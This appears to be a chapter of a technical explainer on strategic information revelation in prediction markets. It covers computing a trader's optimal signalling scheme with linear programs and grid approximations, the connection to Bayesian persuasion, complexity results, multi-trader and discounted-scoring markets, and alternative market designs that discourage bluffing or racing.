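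## Computing Alice's best first trade

When signals are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements, no simple rule gives Alice's best first trade, so she has to calculate it. If her signal has two possible values, she can read the answer off a graph of Bob's profit. With three values, the graph is a surface over a triangle, and with more than three, she can't draw it.

### A game in which Alice commits

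Kong and Schoenebeck made the calculation manageable by changing the game. In their version, Alice announces a signalling scheme before she sees her signal, and commits to following it. The three trades then proceed as before.

Bob knows the scheme and Alice has to follow it, so he never has to interpret an unexpected price. Alice only has to find the scheme that leaves him the least profit. Kong and Schoenebeck defend the assumption that she follows a scheme he knows by supposing that the traders meet many times. Bob will then learn what Alice's prices tend to mean, and she can't profit from misleading him forever.

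They also proved that Alice never needs more messages than she has possible signals. Bob's average profit is a weighted sum of his profits after each message, and the weights must satisfy one equation for each of Alice's signals. A problem of this kind always has a best solution with no more non-zero weights than equations. So if Alice has two possible signals, she needs at most two messages. Before this work, nobody knew how to compute her best strategy even with two signals and unlimited computing time.

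### From commitment back to the market

In a real market, Alice isn't bound to follow a scheme, but Anunrojwong and colleagues proved that this makes almost no difference. For any error, however small, the market without commitment has an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which Alice plays within that error of her best scheme. "Approximate" means that a trader might gain by deviating, but by no more than that error.

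The elimination theorem does half the work, by ruling out every scheme that earns her less than the best one. The other half is to show that there is an equilibrium at all. The standard existence theorem covers games with finitely many moves, whereas a price can take infinitely many values. The proof therefore goes by way of an artificial market:

1. The operator allows only a finite list of closely spaced prices, which includes every price that the best scheme uses and every fully informed price. This game has finitely many moves, so it has an equilibrium.
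2. The operator announces Bob's signal after he trades, which keeps the traders' total profit fixed. By the elimination theorem, Alice must be playing a best scheme.
3. The operator drops both rules. Bob now reveals his signal himself, by hiding a code for it in the last digits of his price.

The code costs Bob very little. If he believes the probability is 0.78 and sets the price to 0.7801, he expects to lose about three millionths of a dollar with *b* = 100. But he gains nothing from the code, which is one reason the equilibrium is only approximate. In most information structures he needs no code, because his honest price already depends on his signal.

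The last step also relies on payoffs changing smoothly with prices, and the proof assumes that G has a finite slope at every forecast. Under the LMSR the slope is infinite at 0 and 1, so games in which a price can reach either value need a separate check, like the one for the two coins.

### When Bob's price does not reveal his signal

The traders' total earnings are fixed only if Alice learns Bob's signal. In the exclusive-or game with two fair coins, Alice minimizes Bob's earnings by revealing nothing, but she then learns nothing from his price, and both earn zero. If someone announced Bob's coin after his trade, she would earn the full 69.31 dollars.

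Kong and Schoenebeck recover almost all of this by changing her scheme slightly. Suppose her message names her coin correctly 51% of the time. If the message is "heads", Bob sets the price to 0.49 when he has heads and 0.51 when he has tails. He earns 2 cents on average. Alice can infer his coin from his price, so she then moves the price to 0 or 1 and earns the other $69.29.

They prove that a change of this kind works in general. Suppose two of Bob's signals lead him to the same price after some message. If they would also lead to the same price whichever signal Alice held, she doesn't need to tell them apart. Otherwise, they would lead to different prices for at least one of her signals. She makes that signal slightly more likely to produce the message, and Bob's two prices become different. If the change is small enough, prices that already differed stay different, so she can repeat this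 for every such pair.

One difficulty remains when Alice has to send her message through the price. In the exclusive-or game, both of her messages imply a price of 0.50, so there too she would need to encode the message in the price's last digits. Kong and Schoenebeck's later paper avoids the problem by letting Bob announce his signal along with his forecast.

### Whom Alice persuades

Alice's problem now resembles Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender knows something about the state of the world and commits to a signalling scheme. A receiver sees the message, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action best for the receiver. The sender chooses the scheme so that this action also tends to suit the sender.

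In many applications the receiver has another source of information. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, give the example of an online marketplace that decides what to reveal about a product's quality. Its customers also consult a review site, and the marketplace never sees what they read there.

Anunrojwong and colleagues show that Alice is a sender of this kind. The receiver is an imaginary decision-maker who represents the scoring rule, not Bob. Every decision problem has a convex G, and every convex G corresponds to a decision problem. If G consists of *k* straight pieces, it gives the best expected payoff in a problem with *k* actions, one for each piece. For instance, G(*p*) = max(*p*, 1 − *p*) is the best expected payoff for someone who must call yes or no and gets 1 dollar for a correct call.

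When Alice sets her price, the decision-maker knows only her message. Bob's trade then reveals his signal to the decision-maker, and his profit is the resulting rise in the decision-maker's expected payoff. Alice wants to keep this rise as small as possible. Unlike an ordinary sender, she doesn't otherwise care which action the decision-maker takes.

The reduction also covers smooth rules such as the logarithmic one. The decision-maker then has infinitely many actions, one for each probability they could report.

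### An exact linear program

When G has *k* straight pieces, Anunrojwong and colleagues compute Alice's best scheme exactly with a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them. Computers routinely solve large linear programs.

The unknowns are the probabilities that Alice holds signal *a* and sends message *s*, for every pair of *a* and *s*. Alice could use any messages, so the program first needs a finite list of them. Each message on the list recommends one action for the decision-maker to take before seeing Bob's signal, and one to take after each signal Bob might have. If two messages lead to the same actions, Alice can merge them without changing anyone's payoff. The list therefore needs at most *k*^(|B|+1) messages, where |B| is the number of Bob's possible signals.

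The program then minimizes Bob's average profit under two sets of constraints:

- For each of Alice's signals, the probabilities of holding it and sending the various messages must add up to the probability of that signal.
- After each message, and after each of Bob's signals, no other action may give the decision-maker a higher expected payoff than the recommended one.

Once a message fixes the actions, every expected payoff is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so the whole problem is linear.

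As an example, take the information structure in which Alice did best to disguise a low signal 18% of the time, and replace the logarithmic rule with 1 dollar for a correct call of yes or no. (A very slight curve would again make this rule strictly proper.) There are two actions and Bob has two signals, so the list has 2³ = 8 messages. The best scheme uses two of them:

- "Call yes, whatever Bob's signal is." Alice always sends this when her signal is high, and 21% of the time when it is low.
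- "Call no, but switch to yes if Bob's signal is high." She sends this the rest of the time.

| Alice's first trade | Alice earns, in cents | Bob earns, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals her signal | 20.1 | 5.4 |
| Reveals nothing | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| Disguises a low signal 21% of the time | 21.2 | 4.3 |

The 21% figure comes from the constraint on actions. If Alice sends the first message and Bob's signal is low, yes and no are equally likely, so the decision-maker is just willing to keep calling yes. If Alice disguised low signals more often, Bob's low signal would change the call, and he would earn money from it.

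### A shorter list of messages

The list grows quickly with the number of Bob's possible signals. With 10 straight pieces and 5 signals, it has a million messages. Anunrojwong and colleagues therefore call the algorithm efficient only if Bob has few possible signals.

*k* messages are enough, one for each action. Suppose two messages lead the decision-maker to the same action before Bob's signal arrives, though perhaps to different actions afterwards. If Alice merges them, the decision-maker's payoff before Bob trades stays the same. After he trades, the decision-maker knows less than with separate messages, so their payoff can't be higher. Bob's profit is the payoff after he trades minus the payoff before, so the merger can't raise it.

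In the shorter program, a message no longer determines what the decision-maker does after seeing Bob's signal. The program therefore adds an unknown for each pair of a message and one of Bob's signals, and requires it to be at least as large as the expected payoff from every action. Minimizing Bob's profit lowers this unknown to the expected payoff from the best action. The number of unknowns is then *k* times the combined number of Alice's and Bob's signals. With 10 pieces and 5 signals for Bob, the program uses 10 messages instead of the million.

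The example above fits this pattern, with two actions and two messages. The argument works because of Alice's unusual aim. An ordinary sender may need to steer the receiver's action separately for each piece of outside information, and merging messages could then lower the sender's payoff.

### A grid of public beliefs

The rules that operators use are curved, and Anunrojwong and colleagues give approximation schemes for them. These are algorithms that come within any chosen error of the best answer. Their running time grows only as a power of the problem's size and of one divided by the error, provided that certain quantities stay small.

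One of the schemes is for an Alice with few possible signals. It searches over public beliefs about her signal, as in the graph of Bob's profit, but checks only the points on a grid:

1. List every public belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/*K*, for some whole number *K*.
2. Compute Bob's expected profit at each of these beliefs from the joint distribution.
3. Give each belief a weight, which is the probability that Alice's message leads to it. The weights must add up to 1, and the weighted average of the beliefs must equal the prior.
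4. Use a linear program to find the weights that minimize Bob's average profit.

Bayes' rule turns the weights into a signalling scheme. If Alice holds signal *a*, the probability that she sends the message for a given belief is that belief's weight times the probability of *a* under that belief, divided by the prior probability of *a*.

In the two-coin game, let *q* be the public belief that Alice's coin is heads, which starts at ½. A grid for *q* with steps of ¼ has five points.

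| Public belief *q* | Alice's price | Bob's expected profit, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | 0.125 | 0.138 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0.311 |
| ¾ | 0.375 | 0.549 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The weights satisfy two equations, so we only need to check solutions that use at most two beliefs. Putting all the weight on ½ leaves Bob 0.311 bits. Splitting it equally between ¼ and ¾ leaves him 0.343 bits, and splitting it equally between 0 and 1 leaves him 0.5. The uneven splits leave him 0.366 bits for 0 and ¾, and 0.425 for ¼ and 1. Putting all the weight on ½ leaves Bob the least, so Alice should keep the belief there, which means waiting.

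This grid happens to contain the right answer, ½. On a grid in thirds, which omits ½, Alice does best by splitting the weight equally between ⅓ and ⅔. Her message then matches her coin two thirds of the time, and Bob earns 0.325 bits. She loses 0.014 bits compared with waiting, or 95 cents with *b* = 100. A grid in ninths also omits ½, but the loss falls to about 10 cents.

The grid method also works when Alice's best trade reveals only part of what she knows. In the single-bit example under the logarithmic rule, her best messages led to beliefs of 0 and 0.81 that her signal was high. With a grid in tenths, the best beliefs are 0 and 0.8, so she disguises a low signal 19% of the time instead of 18%, which barely lowers her expected payoff.

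### Why a fine grid is good enough

The general proof starts from the best scheme and replaces each of its beliefs with a random belief on the grid. The replacement assigns each signal its share of *K* random draws from the original belief. These shares are multiples of 1/*K*, and on average they equal the original belief, so the new scheme still averages to the prior. If *K* is large, the shares are nearly always close to the original belief.

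The remaining step is to show that a small change in the public belief changes Bob's profit only slightly. For this, Anunrojwong and colleagues assume that G is locally Hölder continuous, which means that when two forecasts are close, their values of G differ by at most a fixed multiple of some positive power of the distance between them. The logarithmic rule satisfies this condition, even though its G becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1.

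The guarantee requires far more steps than the examples above needed. For a signal with two values and a tolerance of 0.01 in the beliefs, the formula for *K* gives about 120,000 steps. The number of values Alice's signal can take is a more serious limit. In steps of 0.01, a two-valued signal has 101 possible beliefs, a three-valued one has 5,151, and a six-valued one has about 97 million.

Kong and Schoenebeck had already found an approximation scheme for when Alice has few possible signals. Their grid covers messages instead of beliefs. They describe each message by the probability that each of Alice's signals produces it, list all the messages on a fine grid, and use a linear program to choose among them. Some of these messages are redundant because they lead to the same belief. For example, a message sent 20% of the time after "high" and 40% after "low" leads to the same belief as one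 sent 40% of the time after "high" and 80% after "low". For a two-valued signal in steps of 0.01, their list has 10,201 entries, while a grid of beliefs has 101.

Their assumption about the scoring rule is also stronger. G must be a sum over the outcomes, with the same convex function applied to each outcome's probability. That function must be zero at 0 and 1 and mustn't change too abruptly near either end. The logarithmic and quadratic rules satisfy this, once a constant is subtracted from the quadratic G. The spherical rule does not, because its G is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which can't be split into a separate term for each outcome. It does meet the Hölder condition.

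### Few outcomes instead of few signals

If Alice has many signals, a grid over beliefs about her signal is too large. Bob's profit depends only on what her message implies about the event and his own signal, so when there are few outcomes and Bob has few signals, Anunrojwong and colleagues use a grid over joint beliefs about the event and Bob's signal.

This needs an extra condition, because Alice can only produce mixtures of the beliefs that her own signals would justify. The linear program in the paper's appendix omits this condition. Its minimum is therefore always zero, because it allows beliefs that settle the event and leave Bob nothing to earn. One fix is to divide the space of joint beliefs into small cells, with one message for each cell. The unknowns are again the joint probabilities of each signal and message, and linear constraints keep the belief after each message inside its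 cell.

The shorter list of messages gives another method, which works when there are few outcomes, however many signals Bob has. Alice replaces the curved G with straight lines that touch it from below, then solves the exact program with those lines. For a yes-or-no event under the LMSR with *b* = 100, roughly 110 lines are enough to stay within a cent of G everywhere. This approximation changes Bob's profit under any scheme by at most a cent, so the scheme the program finds is within two cents of the best one. The number of lines needed rises quickly with the number of outcomes.

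The problem therefore remains difficult only when the market has many outcomes and Alice has many possible signals. An example is a market on which of a hundred films will win a prize, where Alice has read dozens of reviews.

### Testing for substitutes

An operator may care more about whether Alice will reveal everything at once than about her exact scheme. Chen and Waggoner left open how hard it is to test for this. Checking the weak version takes only two calculations of Bob's profit, but checking the moderate version takes one for every fixed way of grouping the values of Alice's signal, and six values can be grouped in 203 ways.

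The strong version allows infinitely many schemes, but it is easier to test when G is piecewise linear. Anunrojwong and colleagues note that their linear program, which minimizes Bob's profit, can be used as the test. The signals are strong substitutes if the minimum equals Bob's profit when Alice reveals everything, and strong complements if it equals his profit when she reveals nothing. With the shorter list of messages, the test stays efficient however many signals Bob has.

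For a curved G, an approximate answer isn't always precise enough to determine whether the signals are strong substitutes. If full revelation comes within a cent of the computed minimum, they may be strong substitutes or may narrowly fail to be. Either way, Alice has almost nothing to gain by holding back, which is probably what the operator wants to know.

A quicker check can sometimes rule out substitutes. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove that when a decision-maker has finitely many actions, one signal can lower the value of another only if the first signal sometimes changes the best action. If Alice's signal never changes the best action, it is worth nothing alone. It may still be worth something together with Bob's, so revealing it can raise the value of Bob's signal but cannot lower it.

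This fits the earlier example of the manager who acts only when at least 80% sure, for whom two 80% signals were complements. The condition works in only one direction. In one example from Shah and colleagues, either of two signals can change the best action, yet seeing one makes the other 2.25 times as valuable, because the signals are relevant to different choices. Shah and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

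### How hard the general problem is

Anunrojwong and colleagues ended their 2020 paper with several open questions. They wanted efficient algorithms that need fewer assumptions, and they noted that nobody had proved any version of the market problem intractable. Nobody seems to have published such a proof since.

The closest result comes from *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studies several senders who each send a message to the same receiver. The paper proves that finding one sender's best scheme, when the others' schemes are fixed, is NP-hard even with two senders. An efficient algorithm for this problem would therefore give efficient algorithms for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Even approximating the best scheme is NP-hard.

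This resembles Alice's position, with the other sender's message in place of Bob's signal, but the proof uses specially constructed payoffs for the sender, while Alice's payoff has a particular form. When G has straight pieces, that form allows the shorter list of messages, so her problem is easy even with many outcomes, actions and signals. Anunrojwong and colleagues suspected that further progress would need facts specific to markets, and the form of Alice's payoff seems to be one. It is still unclear whether her problem becomes hard under a curved rule when there are many outcomes and Alice has many possible signals.

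Under the LMSR, the same problem appears in cryptography. Pauwels, Gisin and Renner (2026), in *Bipartite Bound Information Exists*, consider two people who want to create a secret key from related data, while an eavesdropper holds data of her own. One measure of how much secrecy they share is the intrinsic information, which is the mutual information between their data given a blurred version of the eavesdropper's, with the blurring chosen to make that mutual information as small as possible. If the event and Bob's signal replace the two people's data, and Alice's signal replaces the eavesdropper's, the intrinsic information is exactly what Bob earns under Alice's best scheme.

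When all the data have finitely many possible values, some way of blurring achieves the minimum, so by this link Alice always has a best scheme under the LMSR. Pauwels and colleagues also construct an example with two bits and a three-valued signal in which the intrinsic information can't be brought to zero. In the corresponding market, Bob earns something whatever Alice does.

Some neighbouring problems about the value of information are known to be hard:

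- Chen and Waggoner study a buyer who must choose which signals to buy on a limited budget. If the signals are weak substitutes, an efficient algorithm gets at least 63% of the best possible value. In general, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction without an exponential number of queries about what combinations of signals are worth.
- Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, ask by what factor perfect information could raise a decision-maker's payoff if the payoffs were chosen to make this factor as large as possible. Deciding whether the factor reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.

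Neither result carries over to Alice, who already has her signal and faces a known scoring rule.

### What Alice has to know

All of these algorithms start from a complete table of the joint distribution, and they are efficient relative to the size of that table. If Alice's signal consists of 20 yes-or-no clues, it has over a million possible values, and the table needs entries for each of them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) shows that, in ordinary persuasion, the difficulty of the problem can depend heavily on how the input is described. When the payoffs of the receiver's actions are independent but follow different distributions, a short description lists each distribution separately. Computing the sender's best expected payoff from that description is #P-hard, which is thought to be even harder than NP-hard. But if the sender can draw random samples from the joint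 distribution, an efficient algorithm gets close to the best scheme, provided the receiver will accept advice very slightly worse than the best action.

Alice may also not know how Bob's signal relates to the event. Vurankaya and Topcu designed an algorithm for a sender with a similar problem, who faces the same kind of receiver many times and sees only which of two actions the receiver takes. The sender first tries different messages to learn about the receiver's other source of information, then settles on one scheme. The average loss per round is roughly proportional to one over the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. Few prediction markets would repeat often enough under the same conditions for Alice to learn this way, although she would learn more from Bob's prices than from a choice between two actions.

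### A fourth trade

The other question from 2020 concerns longer games. If Bob trades again after Alice's second trade, his first trade may no longer be honest. After Alice's opening price, he is in the position she had in the three-trade game and has to choose his own signalling scheme. His best scheme depends on what her price has revealed, so Alice would have to solve his problem for each opening price she wanted to evaluate.

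Anunrojwong and colleagues thought even this game might need new techniques for working backwards. No general algorithm for it seems to have appeared by late 2026. Progress could be quick, because AI systems now prove theorems in this area. For *Persuasion by Parts* (2026), a paper on simple persuasion rules, the human authors posed the questions and tidied the arguments, and AI systems found the proofs that worked.

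## More traders, more rounds and rules that discourage waiting

If the traders' signals are independent or conditionally independent, the results for three trades extend to any finite number of traders and trades, provided that everyone knows the order of trading. A fourth trade causes serious problems only if the signals are neither independent nor conditionally independent.

### Treating several traders as one Bob

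Suppose Alice trades first and last, and Bob and Carol each trade once in between. For Alice, this is the same as facing a single trader who holds both of their signals. Bob's and Carol's trades together pay the same as one trade that moves the price from Alice's first price to Carol's. Chen and colleagues use this composite trader to break a long market into three-trade games.

When traders' signals are conditionally independent, we can work backwards from each trader's last trade, which is honest. Suppose Alice has two trades left. Everyone who trades between them can be treated as a single trader, Bob, whose signal is conditionally independent of hers, so she reveals everything she knows at the first of the two. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier trade in turn.

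This is also the only equilibrium if the signals are informative and distinct. If there were another, it would have a last trade that isn't honest. Everyone would trade honestly after that, so this trade and the same trader's next one would be the first and last trades of a three-trade game. Honest trading is the only equilibrium of that game, so the trade would have to be honest, which is a contradiction.

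Extra traders give Alice more reason to hurry. If the event has even odds and each trader has a signal that is right 80% of the time, the trader whose signal reaches the price first earns $19.27, the second $12.65 and the third $9.24. Waiting for Bob costs Alice $6.63, and waiting for both Bob and Carol costs her $10.03.

The argument has a small gap. Chen and colleagues state their independence conditions for each pair of traders, but Alice's signal must be independent of everything the composite trader knows. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two coins, Carol learns only whether the coins match, and the market is on whether both land heads. Any two of these signals are independent, yet Bob and Carol together can work out Alice's coin. Alice could earn $21.58 by revealing her coin at the start, but if she waits for both of them to trade, she has no private information left to profit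 from. The condition must therefore cover groups of traders as well as pairs.

### Waiting for the others to finish

When traders' signals are independent, Gao and colleagues apply the three-trade result to the trader who finishes last. She reveals nothing until everyone else has made their final trade. Her earlier turns therefore change nothing, and the same reasoning applies to whoever finishes just before her. In every equilibrium, each trader reveals information only after everyone who finishes before them has made their final trade.

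Take a market with five trades, in the order Bob, Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice. Bob finishes first, then Carol, then Alice.

| Trade | Trader | What the trader does in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | Reveals all, some or none of his signal |
| 2 | Alice | Leaves the price alone |
| 3 | Bob | Reveals whatever he has held back |
| 4 | Carol | Reveals her signal |
| 5 | Alice | Reveals her signal |

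There is a family of equilibria because Bob doesn't care when he reveals his signal. Alice leaves the price alone between his two trades, so together they pay him the same as a single trade. The operator would prefer him to reveal his signal immediately, but he has no reason to. Alice's inaction also removes his incentive to bluff. If she responded to his first price by revealing her own signal, he could gain by setting a misleading price and then correcting hers.

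Three fair coins show what Alice gains. If the market is on whether all three land heads, the first coin to reach the price earns $9.56, the second $10.79 and the third $17.33. If Bob reveals his coin at trade 1, Alice can earn $10.79 by revealing hers at trade 2 or $17.33 by waiting until trade 5. (The coins don't satisfy the distinguishability condition that the theorem assumes, so they illustrate the incentive and not the full result.)

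Gao and colleagues also consider markets where traders can choose when to trade. Their results suggest that with 100 trading slots and three traders, nobody would reveal anything in the first 97 slots. What happened in the last three would depend on how the market handled trades that arrived at the same time.

### Signals in between

The composite-trader argument works because trading preserves both kinds of independence. Chen and colleagues prove that, after any price a trader sets in equilibrium, independent signals remain independent and conditionally independent signals remain conditionally independent.

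Other signals can change from substitutes to complements while the market is running. In the earlier single-bit example, the signals were weak substitutes when the market opened, and Alice did best to disguise some of her low signals with a price of 0.64. After that price, the signals are weak complements, because Bob's signal is worth about 0.02 bits if he reveals it next and about 0.06 bits if he reveals it after Alice has revealed the rest of hers.

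In the three-trade game, Bob has only one turn, so he can't gain by waiting. If he had a second turn, he would prefer to wait. Alice chose her strategy for disguising her signal on the assumption that Bob would reveal his immediately, so it may no longer be her best strategy. Merging several traders into one Bob doesn't solve this problem, because a combined Bob who holds back doesn't behave like the honest Bob of the three-trade game.

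### When nobody knows which trade is last

Many real markets have no fixed order of trading, and anyone may trade again before the market closes. Chen and colleagues model this as a game that can go on forever.

The result hardly changes with conditionally independent signals. If the signals are informative and distinct, immediate revelation is the only equilibrium in which traders reveal all their information within a finite number of trades.

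With independent signals that satisfy the general informativeness condition, there is no such equilibrium. If there were, one trader, say Bob, would make the last trade that reveals anything, and Alice would make the last such trade before his. Both would have to trade honestly, because these two trades reveal whatever is still hidden. But Alice can trade again after Bob, and the three trades form a game with independent signals in which she gains by bluffing if Bob believes her. She therefore wouldn't trade honestly, so the equilibrium can't exist.

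In the two-coin game, whoever reveals first earns $21.58 and whoever reveals second earns $34.66. The last trade used to determine who got the larger share, but if there is no last trade, each trader can hold out for the larger share. Chen and colleagues compare this to bargaining, where two people can create a surplus together but have to agree on how to divide it.

The theorem allows the price to get ever closer to the fully informed one without reaching it. Whether it does depends on the security, as discussed in the next section. Gao and colleagues also left open whether the endless game with independent signals has an equilibrium.

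### Shrinking later payoffs

People bargain faster if the surplus shrinks while they argue. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to the market with a discounted LMSR. The operator chooses a number δ between 0 and 1. Alice and Bob alternate, and their first two trades pay the usual amounts. The operator multiplies the payoffs of the next two by δ, those of the two after that by δ², and so on.

*Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, a 2008 University of Michigan press release about an early version of the work, describes this as charging people for later trades. The discount shrinks losses as well as gains, so it isn't quite a fee. Someone who trades only once still does best by being honest, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which price is best. Traders still reveal conditionally independent signals at once, because the discount further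 reduces what they would earn later by waiting or bluffing.

For independent signals, Chen and colleagues define the information deficit, D_n, as the average relative entropy of the fully informed price with respect to the price after *n* trades. It is zero once the price reflects all the traders' information. Before discounting, trade *n* earns D_(n−1) − D_n on average, so the deficit is also the profit the traders have yet to earn. In the two-coin game, it starts at 0.811 bits.

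The complementarity coefficient, C, compares the signals' separate values with their joint value:

C = (value of Alice's signal alone + value of Bob's signal alone) / value of both signals together.

The sum of the signals' separate values divided by their joint value is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. This ratio is (0.311 + 0.311)/0.811, or 0.767, for the two coins, and 1.21 for two 80% signals at even odds.

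These two quantities limit how much information can stay hidden in any equilibrium, if the market opens at the prior:

1. Alice must earn at least what her signal is worth alone, because she could reveal it in her first trade and then stop. Bob could do the same, and with independent signals anything Alice has already revealed can only help him. Together they therefore earn at least C × D_0.
2. The first 2*k* trades earn at most D_0 − D_2k. All later trades together earn at most δ^*k* × D_2k, because the discount has shrunk them by at least that factor.
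3. So C × D_0 ≤ D_0 − D_2k + δ^*k* × D_2k, which rearranges to

D_2k ≤ D_0(1 − C)/(1 − δ^*k*).

The second step assumes that the deficit doesn't rise along the way, which is true if every price matches the information it reveals.

For the coins, D_0(1 − C) is 0.189 bits, or $13.08, which is what a trader gains by going second. With δ = 0.9, the deficit after 12 trades is at most 0.189/(1 − 0.9⁶), or 0.403 bits.

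This bound never falls below 0.189 bits, however many trades it covers. But after 12 trades, the rest of the market is a new game with independent signals, so the same argument applies again, starting from the current deficit. Let C_min be the coefficient's lowest value in any of these later games. Each further block of 2*k* trades then multiplies the bound by at most (1 − C_min)/(1 − δ^*k*). If C_min is above zero, this factor is below 1 when *k* is large enough for δ^*k* to be below C_min, so the deficit falls exponentially.

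For the coins, C never falls below 0.764, whatever the traders have revealed. With δ = 0.9, the bound roughly halves every 12 trades.

| δ | Largest possible deficit after 12 trades, in bits | After 24 trades | After 48 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.403 | 0.203 | 0.052 |
| 0.99 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

With δ = 0.99, the bound is of no use to the operator until the 54th trade. It describes the worst case, and an actual equilibrium may do much better.

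### What discounting costs

Discounting doesn't raise the operator's maximum loss. If we rearrange the payments, their total is a weighted average of the amounts by which each even-numbered price improved on the opening price:

(1 − δ)[S(p₂) − S(p₀)] + δ(1 − δ)[S(p₄) − S(p₀)] + δ²(1 − δ)[S(p₆) − S(p₀)] + …

The weights add up to 1, so with *b* = 100 and even odds the operator still loses at most $69.31. In effect, the operator pays for an accurate price throughout the market, not just at the end, which seems sensible if early forecasts are useful.

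The main drawback is that the market pays little for late news. Suppose someone receives a signal after 12 trades that is worth $8.23 before discounting. With δ = 0.9 it earns them only $4.37, and after 60 trades it would earn 35 cents. If the signal takes an hour's work to find, probably nobody will look for it. A steep discount therefore works well when traders have all their evidence at the start, but not for a product launch where the most important test takes place in the final week.

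Discounting also makes it harder to close a position. If Alice buys 100 yes-shares in the first trade and sells 100 in the thirteenth, the sale offsets only 53% of her stake, because only the sale is discounted.

The discount does not always stop bluffing either. In the coin game where the announcer is wrong one time in ten, if Bob trusts Alice, pretending to have heads when she has tails costs her $36.81 at first and earns her $87.89 later. Discounting reduces the later gain, but the bluff is still profitable unless δ is below 0.42.

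*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) makes the same objection and proposes a different discount. Chen and colleagues multiply the new score and the old score in a trade by the same factor. Ban instead gives each forecast a weight that depends on when the trader made it, so the two scores in a trade have different weights. Because logarithmic scores are never positive, the weights rise over time, so that any remaining uncertainty lowers a late forecaster's score more. Each trader still pays the weighted score that the previous trader collects, so the payments in the middle cancel.

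Ban proves that, under fairly mild conditions, steep enough weights make prompt honesty an equilibrium unless the signals are perfectly correlated given the outcome. In the example of two coins with a reliable announcer, a weight can fail because Alice's last price is always 0 or 1 and always correct. Its score is therefore zero, and a larger weight leaves it at zero, so she isn't punished for waiting.

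Ban also examines normally distributed signals, whose correlation given the outcome can take any value between −1 and 1. Under the ordinary logarithmic rule, traders are honest and prompt if the correlation is weak, but not if it is strongly positive or strongly negative. This supports the earlier finding that honest trading can persist under small departures from conditional independence. Under the quadratic rule, traders are not honest and prompt at any level of correlation.

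### Paying traders against someone else's forecast

Another approach removes the term that Alice can manipulate, the score of the price she replaces. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) has traders report two forecasts: a private forecast based only on their own evidence, and a full forecast that also uses what they have learned from others. The operator scores only a trader's last full forecast and subtracts the score of another trader's private forecast. Alice then gains nothing by misleading Bob, because her prices can't change his private forecast.

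Alice might still try to trade just after someone whose private forecast was especially poor. To prevent this, the operator compares her forecast with whichever of the other traders' private forecasts gives her the highest expected payoff, regardless of when she trades.

This is expensive, because the payments no longer cancel. The operator may have to pay every trader the largest possible difference between two scores. Under the quadratic rule that difference is 2, so the operator could lose up to 20 with ten traders, while an ordinary market that opens at even odds loses at most 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule the loss has no limit, because someone's private forecast may give the true outcome a probability close to zero. Ghoneim and Williamson argue that no cheaper design could drop the same restrictions on trading.

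The design also leaves some traders a reason to wait. Ghoneim and Williamson assume that traders can't change what they learn from others by choosing when to trade, but in the three-trade game, Alice learns Bob's signal by waiting for his price. Waiting improves her final forecast's score without changing the benchmark. She also gains nothing by reporting her private forecast honestly, because it affects only other people's payments. Ban adds that experts often can't tell which part of their belief comes from private information.

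The last version of the design, which is meant to work without any restrictions, has a more basic flaw. After the event, the operator scores both of a trader's forecasts and pays the higher score. Suppose Alice believes the probability is 0.70, the benchmark is 0.50 and the operator uses the quadratic rule. If she reports 0.70 twice, she expects to earn 0.08. If she reports 1 in one forecast and 0 in the other, she earns 0.50 whatever happens, because one of them must be right.

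Ban describes a simpler way to remove the conflict between traders, which is to pay each of them the score of the final forecast. Everyone then wants that forecast to be accurate, so nobody gains by misleading the others. But traders have no reason to reveal their information early, and those who know nothing are paid as much as those who know a lot.

### Paying for speed only when it is useful

Traders can also be too quick. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, give the example of "courtsiders", who attend tennis matches and send the score to gamblers a few seconds before the broadcast. The price would have changed seconds later anyway, so the gamblers profit but the forecast is hardly more useful. For a similar advantage in finance, a company spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 14.5 to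 13.1 milliseconds.

People in a race like this can spend as much on finding information as it is worth. Suppose four people compete to find a fact worth 1 dollar, and each cent a person spends adds 3 percentage points to their chance of finding it. If several find it, each of them is equally likely to be first and win the dollar. In equilibrium, each person spends about 25 cents, so together they spend almost exactly what they expect to win. If they coordinated, each would spend about 10 cents, and together they would keep about 36 cents on average.

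Schoenebeck and colleagues propose two markets for different situations. If the forecast matters only at a deadline, the operator pays everyone as if they had reported last, so the order of reports makes no difference and nobody has a reason to race.

If the forecast gradually becomes less useful, the operator runs a Marginal Value Prediction Market. The operator calculates what the price would have been at each moment without Alice's report. Her pay is the difference between the real price's score and that price's score, added up over time, with more weight on the times when a good forecast is more valuable.

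For example, suppose half of a forecast's value comes from the first hour and half from the time after that. Alice and Bob have 80% signals, the event has even odds, and Bob reports after an hour. If Alice reports at once, she earns half of $19.27 for the first hour, when hers is the only report, and half of $12.65 afterwards, when her report adds to Bob's, for a total of $15.96. If she waits an hour, she earns only the second part, $6.32. She therefore has a strong reason to report promptly, but no reason to spend heavily on reporting a millisecond sooner.

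Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that this market has an equilibrium in which traders report honestly and immediately. In this equilibrium, traders also spend the amount on speed that is best for traders and operator combined, among strategies that treat all traders alike. The proof assumes that spending more brings diminishing returns, that the signals are equally informative and conditionally independent, and that each trader reports only once.

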